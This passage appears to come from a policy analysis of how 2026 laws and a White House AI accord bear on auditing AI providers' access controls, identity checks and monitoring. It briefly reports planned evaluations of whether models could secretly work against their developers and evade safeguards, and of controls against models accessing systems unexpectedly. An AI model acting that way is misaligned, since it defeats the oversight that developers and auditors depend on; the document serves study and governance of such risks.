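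The law has no such oversight condition for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with making or releasing one, so identity checks for users of dangerous biological capabilities fit its scope more easily than checks meant to keep out hackers.

Even where the law applies, an auditor could find that a company complies although its controls are weak. A company that promises in its framework to "verify high-risk users" may keep that promise with a false accept rate of 40%. Promising a rate below 5% would give the auditor a specific figure to test. The law may discourage such precise promises, because the auditor's report must describe any material failure to comply. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, and companies must explain how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards work.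 An ambitious auditor could use those provisions to ask for some of the records in the audit table.

The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. The access to Mythos Preview through a contractor would probably not have qualified, because the group involved reportedly used the model for harmless tasks and there is no sign that it obtained the weights.

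California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates auditors but doesn't require any audits. From 2029, anyone who audits controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law must be on a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A voluntary audit of a trusted-access programme wouldn't fall under this rule unless state law required the programme's controls. It might if the company had promised the controls in its framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the fine for breaking such a promise can reach $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

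Two parts of AB 1405 would help with the problems above. Auditors must report any material gaps in the evidence or access they received, which would include traffic the provider didn't keep. They also can't audit their own work for the company, so a firm that designed a provider's monitoring couldn't later certify it. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job at the company only while they take part in the audit, whereas an earlier version would have stopped them from joining it for 12 months afterward.

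The EU AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. A framework could describe identity checks and monitoring, but as a policy document it wouldn't normally contain the application records or traffic samples an auditor needs, so the AI Office would have to obtain those separately.

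The commitment with the earliest deadlines is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it is one page long. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't name a common auditor or set a single testing method.

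At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the controls should stop models from accessing technical systems in unexpected ways. Such controls address what models do on their own more than what malicious customers do with them. Under the accord, companies should also monitor models for cybersecurity risks during deployment, which could include misuse by customers, but the published descriptions don't mention identity checks or stolen accounts.

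OpenAI's first agreements with outside evaluators have a similar focus. OpenAI says they support its commitments under the accord. ITPro reports that Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of these assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers how OpenAI approves Daybreak users or how many of their accounts are stolen.

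The companies could add those questions without a new law, because the accord lets them choose their auditors' methods. The January standards would be a good place to define misuse, set limits on the error rates and specify which results count as failures.
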